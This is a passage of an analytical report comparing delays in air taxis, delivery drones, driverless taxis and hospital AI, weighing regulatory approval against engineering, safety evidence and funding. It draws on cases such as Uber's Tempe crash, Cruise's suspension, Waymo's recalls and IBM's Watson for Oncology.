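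Joby may be able to charge passengers sooner under the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, an FAA scheme for early operations. It has flown demonstrations under the scheme in Texas and Florida, but says it can carry paying passengers only after the FAA's pilots have started the certification flights. Joby also plans piloted tests between landing sites in Dubai before the end of 2026, though it had once hoped to be in service there by early 2026.

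Archer is further behind. Its aircraft, Midnight, has not yet changed from hovering to flying on its wing with a pilot on board. Joby's aircraft did this in April 2025, and Archer hopes to do it by the end of 2026. In November the FAA gave Midnight a market survey certificate, an experimental approval for showing an aircraft to potential customers. *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the certificate covers only flights from conventional runways. After the transition flight, Archer needs another 50 hours of flight tests before it can ask for the same approval for vertical flight. Adam Goldstein, its chief executive, plans to be the first passenger in 2027. Uber's paper noted that experimental approvals of this kind did not permit paying passengers, so the next few passengers may well fly free too.

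Joby has had an operating certificate since 2022 and Archer since 2024, but both obtained them using conventional aircraft. Neither has a certified aircraft of its own to use in ordinary service. Joby has paying passengers because it bought Blade's passenger business in 2025, but they fly in helicopters. Moadel (2026), in *Joby Gains 4% on Revenue Beat and Raised Outlook*, attributes Joby's rising share price to a ride-booking business it bought.

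Archer is turning to military work to pay for Midnight. It lost $274.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.1 million, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026). Some of that loss came from stock-based pay and acquisition costs, but at that rate, six more months of delay would add about $550 million in losses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Archer has nearly completed a deal to buy three Boeing businesses, including Insitu, a drone maker with more than $200 million in expected annual revenue, and Wisk, the former Kitty Hawk venture. Goldstein wants Insitu's revenue to offset Archer's spending on Midnight.

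### Amazon's drones

On 1 December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, showed a television audience a small drone that he said could deliver packages of up to five pounds in half an hour. He thought the service might be possible in four or five years, but said it could not start before 2015 because the FAA would not have rules until then. Congress had told the agency in 2012 to integrate drones safely into American airspace by September 2015.

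Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in 2016, in a small trial near Cambridge in England. Regular deliveries to American customers began only in December 2022, in one town in California and one in Texas. By May 2023, Amazon had made about 100 deliveries in the two towns. Its internal goal for the year was 10,000. It closed the California site in 2024.

FAA restrictions partly explain why Amazon's drone deliveries fell short of its promises. The agency gave Amazon an operating certificate in August 2020 but at first generally prohibited the drones from flying over busy roads or people, which made it hard to serve suburbs. Several of Amazon's drones also crashed at its Oregon test site in 2021, and one crash started a brush fire that burned more than 20 acres.

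In December 2024, two of Amazon's newer MK30 drones fell from about 200 feet during tests in light rain. Bloomberg reported that rain had caused false readings from the lidar, a laser instrument that measures height, and that the software shut off the motors because it calculated that the drones had landed. The earlier model also had switches that detected contact with the ground, but Amazon had removed them from the MK30. MCAS had a similar weakness, since one kind of false reading could trigger a dangerous action. Amazon suspended deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later with new software.

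In October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Arizona, and the company stopped flights in the area for a couple of days. The next month, an MK30 cut an internet cable in Texas. The drone weighs about 80 pounds and could easily kill someone if it fell on them.

### Zipline and Wing

Zipline, a Californian company, started its deliveries in Rwanda. Its fixed-wing drones took off from a catapult and dropped packages by parachute without landing. In early 2016, Zipline announced that it would start delivering blood to hospitals that summer. It made its first deliveries in October, three months late, which is a short delay for this industry.

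Rwanda's government was both Zipline's customer and the authority that approved its flights. Hospitals on poor mountain roads needed blood urgently, and the drones flew mostly over farmland, with few other aircraft at low altitude. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues found in 2022 that drones had cut delivery times by 61% compared with the road, and that 67% less blood expired at hospitals using them. Rwandans therefore got a larger benefit than Americans would get from having toothpaste delivered faster, at a lower risk to people on the ground.

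Zipline passed two million deliveries in early 2026 and says it has never seriously injured anyone. By the calculation used earlier, that record supports a rate below about 1.5 serious injuries per million deliveries. This is good evidence for a delivery service, but most of the deliveries were in places less crowded than Dallas, where Zipline now delivers for Walmart with a different drone.

A leader of Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in November 2015 that it wanted a commercial business by 2017. Wing did not receive approval for a commercial service until April 2019, in Canberra. It started in Virginia that October, with the first operating certificate the FAA had given a drone delivery company. Its standard drone weighs about 15 pounds fully loaded and lowers packages on a cord. Its accidents include one in 2022, when a drone came down on a power line in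 Queensland and cut off electricity to thousands of people. By early 2026, Wing had made around 750,000 deliveries.

Wing and Amazon both had rich owners and dealt with the FAA, but Wing started serving American customers three years earlier. A drone that weighs a fifth as much as another hits with a fifth of the energy at the same speed, so a lighter design needs less proof that it will not fall. Wing accepted smaller packages in exchange for a lighter drone.

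### Flying beyond the operator's sight

Since 2016, the FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, Part 107, have required the operator or a nearby observer to keep the drone in sight, because there is no pilot on board to watch for other aircraft.

Delivery companies can't make money if they have to station observers along the route to watch each drone. If an observer can follow a drone for a mile in each direction, a ten-mile route needs five observers. If each costs $25 an hour and the route handles three deliveries an hour, the observers alone add more than $40 to each delivery.

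Delivery companies also could not get a waiver, the individual permission that firms inspecting pipelines can get, because Part 107 does not allow waivers for carrying other people's goods for payment beyond the operator's sight. They had to obtain the operating certificates designed for small airlines and then seek exemptions from rules that made no sense for drones, such as the requirement to carry a flight manual on board. They also had to show the FAA how the drone would avoid other aircraft without observers. Zipline used microphones to listen for engines, while Amazon used cameras and other sensors. The FAA approved flights without observers for Zipline and Wing in 2023 and for Amazon in 2024.

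Part 108 is supposed to replace this case-by-case system with general rules. Under the 2025 proposal, a company could run up to 100 delivery drones with a permit and would need a certificate for a larger fleet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted industry standards instead of getting a type certificate for each model. The requirements would be stricter for flights over more people.

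*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) describes the rule's slow progress. Congress told the FAA to publish a proposal by September 2024, but the agency did not do so until 7 August 2025. The law gives the FAA 16 months from that date to issue the final rule, which makes the deadline 7 December 2026. A White House office began reviewing the text on 10 July and had not finished by 3 December.

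The main dispute is over when drones must give way to aircraft with people on board, which normally have priority. Under the proposal, a pilot whose aircraft does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a delivery drone, except near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the question for comment in January 2026, and GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

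Drone companies argue that a device that broadcasts an aircraft's position is cheap, and that a drone cannot avoid an aircraft it cannot detect. This is a strong argument for requiring the device but a weaker one for making pilots yield to drones, because pilots would have great difficulty seeing them. A pilot flying at 115 miles an hour who first sees a drone 500 metres ahead has less than ten seconds to recognise it and turn. A crop duster or an old aeroplane without an electrical system would be safer if drones could detect it without a broadcast.

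Even a good rule would leave some problems unsolved. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials consider the rule a starting point for operating on a commercial scale. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a new round of FAA trials covering airports, controlled airspace and flights across borders. The trials follow a programme that ended in 2025 and identified more challenges.

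### Forecasts and outcomes

| Company | What it forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | In 2017: test flights in 2020, paying passengers in 2023 | Gave Elevate to Joby in December 2020 |
| Kitty Hawk | In 2018: service in New Zealand in about three years | Announced its closure in September 2022 |
| Lilium | In 2021: service in 2024 | Filed for insolvency in October 2024 and February 2025 |
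| Volocopter | Passengers at the Paris Olympics in 2024 | Flew a demonstration without passengers, then filed for insolvency that December |
| Joby | Service in 2025, later by the end of 2026 | Now expects 2027 |
| Archer | Service in 2025 | Now expects 2027 |
| Amazon | In 2013: deliveries in four or five years | Small British trial in 2016, regular American deliveries in December 2022 |
| Wing | In 2015: a commercial business by 2017 | Canberra in April 2019, Virginia in October 2019 |
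| Zipline | In early 2016: deliveries in Rwanda that summer | First deliveries in October 2016 |

The drone companies that stayed in business reached customers late, and none of the air taxi companies in the table has reached customers. This fits the idea that evidence about rare failures takes longest to gather where a failure would kill people, but doesn't prove it, because air taxis are also harder to build and cost far more to test.

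### How much of the delay came from regulators

For drones in the United States, regulators caused much of the early delay. When Bezos's five years ended in December 2018, no delivery company had the required FAA certificate. Wing received the first one four months later, so Amazon would have missed his date for an American service even if its drone had been ready. The FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes its approach since 2012 as "phased, incremental", but fourteen years is a long time to go without general rules for flying beyond the operator's sight. Zipline's quick start in Rwanda supports Marc Andreessen's view that approval was the obstacle, though Rwanda's airspace was emptier and its need greater.

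The FAA is a less convincing explanation for Amazon's trouble after 2020. Amazon had a certificate, plenty of money and a competitor that was already delivering. It also had permission for trials in Britain from 2016 but never turned them into a large service. The crashes suggest that engineering problems held it back, and drone delivery was also expensive. In 2022 Business Insider reported on internal documents that projected a cost of $63 per package in 2025, many times the cost of delivery by van. A company with that forecast has little reason to hurry once the project no longer brings useful publicity.

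Engineering explains more of the air taxi companies' delay. Joby has not finished its own flight tests, and Archer has not yet flown the manoeuvre that defines its aircraft, so neither has a finished aircraft that needs only FAA approval. The FAA's change of certification route in 2022 and its late pilot rules might have delayed the companies by a year or two if the aircraft had been ready sooner. They probably caused some delay anyway, because engineers who don't know the final requirements may test the wrong things.

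Joby's explanation is similar. It linked its latest delay to flight tests that must come first and did not blame the FAA. Companies that need a regulator's approval have good reason to avoid criticizing it, but they are unlikely to have invented the unfinished tests.

China shows that a willing regulator can go faster than the FAA, though the comparison is limited. In October 2023, the Chinese regulator gave the manufacturer EHang a type certificate for a pilotless two-seat air taxi, less than three years after the company applied. In March 2025, it gave two operators the certificates they needed to sell sightseeing flights. But EHang's aircraft has no wing and a range of about 20 miles, so the company did not have to prove that the aircraft could change from hovering to winged flight or make the longer trips Uber had in mind. Outsiders also know less about the evidence that the Chinese regulator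 accepted.

Funding mostly determined which companies survived long enough to finish. Lilium and Volocopter failed when investors and governments stopped funding them. They needed so much money because development had already taken years longer than planned and they could sell almost nothing until they had a type certificate. Joby avoided this by raising more. It raised about $576 million shortly before publishing *Joby Reports Third Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2025), and 24/7 Wall St. (2025) put its cash at $978 million. Zipline needed much less before it had a customer, because Rwanda paid for deliveries while the company was still improving its drones.

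## Driverless taxis

Joby applied for its type certificate in 2018 and still does not have one. American carmakers need no such certificate, because federal law lets them declare that their own cars meet the safety standards and start selling them. Driverless cars have still been slow to spread, which suggests that approval is not the main cause of delay in safety-critical industries. Google started its driverless-car project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, first opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

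### Federal and state rules

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for new vehicles under a 1966 law. These standards cover brakes, lights, airbags and many other parts, but none sets a minimum for how well software must drive. A company that adds sensors and computers to an ordinary car therefore usually needs no federal approval. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

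NHTSA does most of its work after a car is on the road. It has required driverless-car companies to report crashes since 2021, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. A software recall usually means sending out an update.

States decide who may drive on their roads. Arizona's governor invited companies to test there in 2015 and required very little of them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third, the deployment permit, for serving the public. To operate without a driver, a company must state the operating domain, certify that the car can stop safely if its software fails, keep a communication link to the car, and tell police and firefighters how to deal with the car. To charge passengers, it also needs a permit from the California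 Public Utilities Commission.

Even California's rules for driverless taxis are light compared with aviation's. Neither the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nor the Public Utilities Commission sets a maximum failure rate or asks a company to trace its code to requirements, but the DMV can suspend a permit immediately.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. The California DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed them.

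On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had done.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
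| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the path, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path, with no room to steer around her. A one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow gently and sounded an alarm |

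The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, far enough to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. Even after the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision entirely. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as the software allowed, and the brakes had acted at once, it would have slowed from over 40 miles an hour to less than 20.

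The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

That left the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, and looked up a second before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and rarely checked how closely its drivers watched the road. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's weak safety management, Arizona's lack of oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Boeing had relied on pilots in much the same way with MCAS. Uber's arrangement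 was arguably worse, because watching a car that nearly always drives itself makes people inattentive.

Arizona's light rules let Uber test driverless cars sooner but didn't bring it much closer to a product. Arizona suspended the tests, and Uber resumed a smaller programme in Pittsburgh in December 2018. In December 2020, the month it gave its air-taxi unit, Elevate, to Joby, Uber handed its driverless-car unit to Aurora Innovation, a self-driving truck developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora. Uber has since offered rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta.

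### Cruise and the DMV

General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. Cruise planned to open a driverless service in its home city in 2019 but did not charge for rides without a driver until 2022. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the fire department complained that their cars got in the way of its engines.

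On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

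When Cruise's staff met officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that the staff had meant to show the officials the whole video without explaining it. A poor internet connection may have interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it saw only the first part and heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

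On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money the business would need and the growing competition.

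The suspension applied only in California, so Cruise could legally have continued elsewhere. It could also have afforded the fines. But it had lost the trust of regulators and the public, and General Motors was reluctant to spend money regaining it. A full account of the crash on the first day would probably not have saved the permit, but it might have made the suspension much shorter.

### Waymo from 2009 to 2026

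In September 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype without a steering wheel. Texas had no law against it. Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

Waymo also expected to grow faster than it did. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day. In November 2026 its whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

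Waymo has still grown quickly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that they could reach a million by early 2026. NetChoice, a technology trade group, put the 2026 figure at about half that, with more than 500,000 rides a week in 11 cities. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculated from state data that California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which makes each ride more expensive to provide.

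Waymo opens each city in stages, starting with closed-course trials, then tests on public roads, and then rides for a limited group. In September 2026 it began admitting people from its waiting lists in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Six weeks later it let anyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). By mid-November it served 15 cities.

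In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix made the same mistake minutes apart when they hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle. Two years later, during a power cut in San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions, and the company had to suspend the service.

Some faults have been hard to fix. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had installed the new software.

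Waymo's cars have had similar trouble on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent (2026), in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. That autumn, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents.

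Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every city, the second time that year it had stopped freeway rides in California (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also issued two fleet-wide recalls, one related to closed lanes and the other because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Passengers could still ride on ordinary streets. The DMV had restricted where Waymo could operate without shutting down the service, a less drastic response than Cruise received.

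### Why 275 million miles are not enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule used for aircraft software, a fleet must drive n miles without a death, where

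n = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred driverless cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years, or about 275 million miles, to show that they were as safe as human drivers. To show that they were 20% safer, they would need about 11 billion miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). It would be hard to blame Waymo for the first death, and another driver started the second crash.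 But the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison can't simply leave these deaths out.

One or two deaths can change the conclusion. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the rate for human drivers had risen to about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles by 2022. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce 3.6 deaths on average. The chance of no deaths would be about 3%, but the chance of at most one would be 12%, so even one death would leave less than 95% confidence that the cars were safer. In a billion miles, the average would be about 13 deaths, and as many as seven would still be good evidence that the cars were safer.

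In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also puts the distance needed at a billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths statistically, and it does not report deaths separately.

Waymo's growth has made that distance much more realistic. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo gave about 50,000 rides a week, estimated that the company might need 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and added between 90 and 100 million in the next six months. At that rate, it drives 275 million miles in about a year and a half and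 would pass a billion in total in 2030. However, the total combines many versions of the software, which makes it weaker evidence about the newest one.

### Injuries and less serious crashes

Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so researchers can already compare how often driverless taxis and human drivers have them. The newest figures come from Waymo, which compares its cars with all human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human figures come from police records of crashes on ordinary streets, with more weight given to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human figure because about a third of such crashes go unreported.

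Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. They had about three of these more serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. They were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but independent researchers have found something similar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. It also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin,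 where there was little data, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The researchers had to read the crash reports and decide which ones an ordinary driver would have reported, so the 68% depends partly on their judgement. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. It also found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. The second result is evidence against the common suspicion that cautious robot cars cause the drivers behind to crash into them.

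The average human driver is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries Waymo prevents today, though some critics correctly note that this average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Newer cars seem to explain little of the difference. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller, but nobody has good data on how far such people drive.

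A more serious problem is that Waymo's data covers a limited range of driving conditions. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The data also includes no significant snow. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the results don't measure safety in the places where the DMV found an imminent hazard. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries is strong for city streets in good weather.

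### Tesla's approach

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar. Tesla relies on cameras, and its equipment is cheaper. It trains its neural networks on video from cars its customers already own, and it hopes to turn those cars into taxis. But glare or fog can make all the cameras fail at once, and Tesla has no lidar to check them against.

In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that more than a million Teslas could work as driverless taxis in 2020. Tesla's taxi service started in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reports that by November the service ran in eight cities in Texas and Florida, which have fewer regulatory obstacles. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still uses supervising drivers because of California's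 rules.

Tesla has also introduced the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin and Dallas. It has started selling the car to selected customers for $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*). The Chinese motoring column 弯道实验室 (2026), in *特斯拉Cybercab现在只能在限定区域跑，什么时候能全域开？*, reports that NHTSA is investigating how Tesla certified a car without controls under standards written for human drivers. If the agency rejects that certification, approval could become an obstacle for Tesla.

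The same column puts Tesla's unsupervised driving at nearly two million miles by the end of September, less than a hundredth of Waymo's total. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 0.21 crashes involving death or serious injury per million miles. To show that its software does no worse than they do, Tesla would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. Its customers have driven billions of miles with the software under supervision, but those miles test the software and an attentive driver together. Tesla may be as safe as Waymo, but it hasn't driven enough unsupervised miles to show it.

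### What delayed driverless cars

Waiting for regulatory approval explains little of the delay in the first decade of driverless taxi development. Arizona and Texas would have let a company carry passengers without a driver years before any company was ready, and Uber and Cruise both had access to permissive states. California's permit process did delay Waymo somewhat. The company opened free driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in November 2022 but could not charge for them until August 2023. Approval matters more now that companies have a working product. In February 2026, for example, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow driverless taxis outside New York City.

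Waymo needed most of its time to make the cars good enough and to find out how good they were. It had some advantages over an aircraft manufacturer. A car can usually pull over when something goes wrong, and most of its collisions are minor, so Waymo could learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Its cars are also compared with human drivers, a much lower standard than aviation's. At an average of 25 miles an hour, human drivers have about one death every three million hours, while aviation regulators want each type of catastrophic failure to happen no more than once in a billion hours.

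Waymo was also unusually well funded. Google spent about $1.1 billion on the project by 2015, and Waymo has raised more than $25 billion from Alphabet and other investors since 2020. General Motors gave up after spending over $10 billion. Few companies could lose money for so long, which helps explain why a rich software company succeeded where an established carmaker did not.

Waymo therefore shows that a technology entrant can transform a safety-critical industry, but not that one can do so quickly, since after seventeen years it serves 15 cities and cannot use their freeways. Its history fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which safety requirements slow learning. Later entrants may fit that account less well, because they can hire experienced engineers and start with much better AI. If Tesla can match Waymo's injury record over tens of millions of unsupervised miles by 2028, much of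 Waymo's delay will have come from going first.

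## AI in hospitals

Most AI in hospitals advises a doctor or nurse rather than acting on its own, so it should need less evidence than a driverless taxi and spread faster. In the United States, some of it has reached patients without any regulator's approval.

### How the FDA clears medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can instead use the De Novo process, and later products can then cite it as their comparison. The FDA requires full approval, usually with clinical trials, only for the riskiest devices. Aviation regulators require more evidence when a failure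 would be worse, but the evidence required under 510(k) also depends on what the older product's maker had to show.

In 2021, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared since 2015. For 126 of them, the summaries described only tests on existing records. Such tests can show that software recognises a disease in old scans, but not that doctors who use it treat patients any better.

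In 2016 Congress also exempted some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, as long as they can check the reasons for themselves.

### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the company soon began adapting it to cancer care. IBM promoted the product, Watson for Oncology, as a revolution in medicine, and a sales representative said it could identify "even new approaches" to treatment. But a 2017 STAT investigation, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that the product's recommendations came entirely from about two dozen doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York.

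Those doctors met IBM's engineers and decided, for each kind of patient, which treatments Watson should show in green (recommended), orange (possible) or red (not recommended). They then trained it further with cases from their own hospital. Watson learned from these cases which treatments the doctors preferred, but not which patients had lived longer, so it could not discover a better treatment than theirs.

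This training was slow. After nearly six years, Watson covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, admitted that keeping it up to date was a struggle. The treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week after a single conference presentation.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started a separate project with IBM in 2012 to build a system that would advise on treatment and match patients with clinical trials. The project was shelved in late 2016. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted the University of Texas's purchasing rules. According to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*, the hospital never put the system into use. The hospital had also switched to new patient-record software, and nobody had updated the IBM system to work with it. Similarly,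 the conditions around the FAA's Advanced Automation System changed faster than IBM could finish the system.

Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that medical records full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes were much harder for software to read than anyone had expected. She also had too few patients to find new patterns. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide even ten thousand people with lung cancer into 1,024 groups of about ten.

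Most research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 such studies and found agreement ranging from 23.2% for breast cancer at a South Korean hospital to 95.83% for ovarian cancer in China, though the ovarian cancer figure comes from only 24 patients. STAT reported that a Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the system.

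Local conditions explain many of the disagreements between Watson and doctors. Watson recommended some breast cancer drugs that patients in China could not get. In South Korea, Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer after insurance began to cover newer drugs, and its agreement with doctors fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of a program's value. A program that always agrees with the doctor is no help, and when the two disagree, either may be wrong. Three studies found that patients lived longer if their treatment matched Watson's advice. However, in at least one of them, patients with advanced cancer were less likely to receive matching treatment and died sooner, which could explain the result. Much simpler programs, which follow published guidelines like a flow chart, agreed with doctors in 81% to 99% of cases in all but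 one of the studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed.

Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, defended the lack of clinical trials of Watson by pointing out that nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes, but Watson's benefit was not obvious like a parachute's. When STAT visited a Florida hospital, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for Watson's advice.

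Watson may have been more useful to hospitals without specialists. In one American study, breast cancer experts agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time whether or not they had seen its advice, while novices' agreement rose from 62.5% to 87.9% after they saw it. That would help patients if the advice was good, but the doctors least able to spot outdated advice were also the most likely to follow it.

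By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and customers had stopped or reduced their cancer projects, according to the marketing magazine MM+M. IBM's health business had nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. In January 2022, it agreed to sell most of the health business's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

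Neither the United States nor South Korea required IBM to run a trial before selling the product, so regulators did not cause this failure. The lack of a requirement probably helped IBM little, because it had no strong evidence to show hospitals when doctors began to doubt the product's advice.

### Epic's sepsis model

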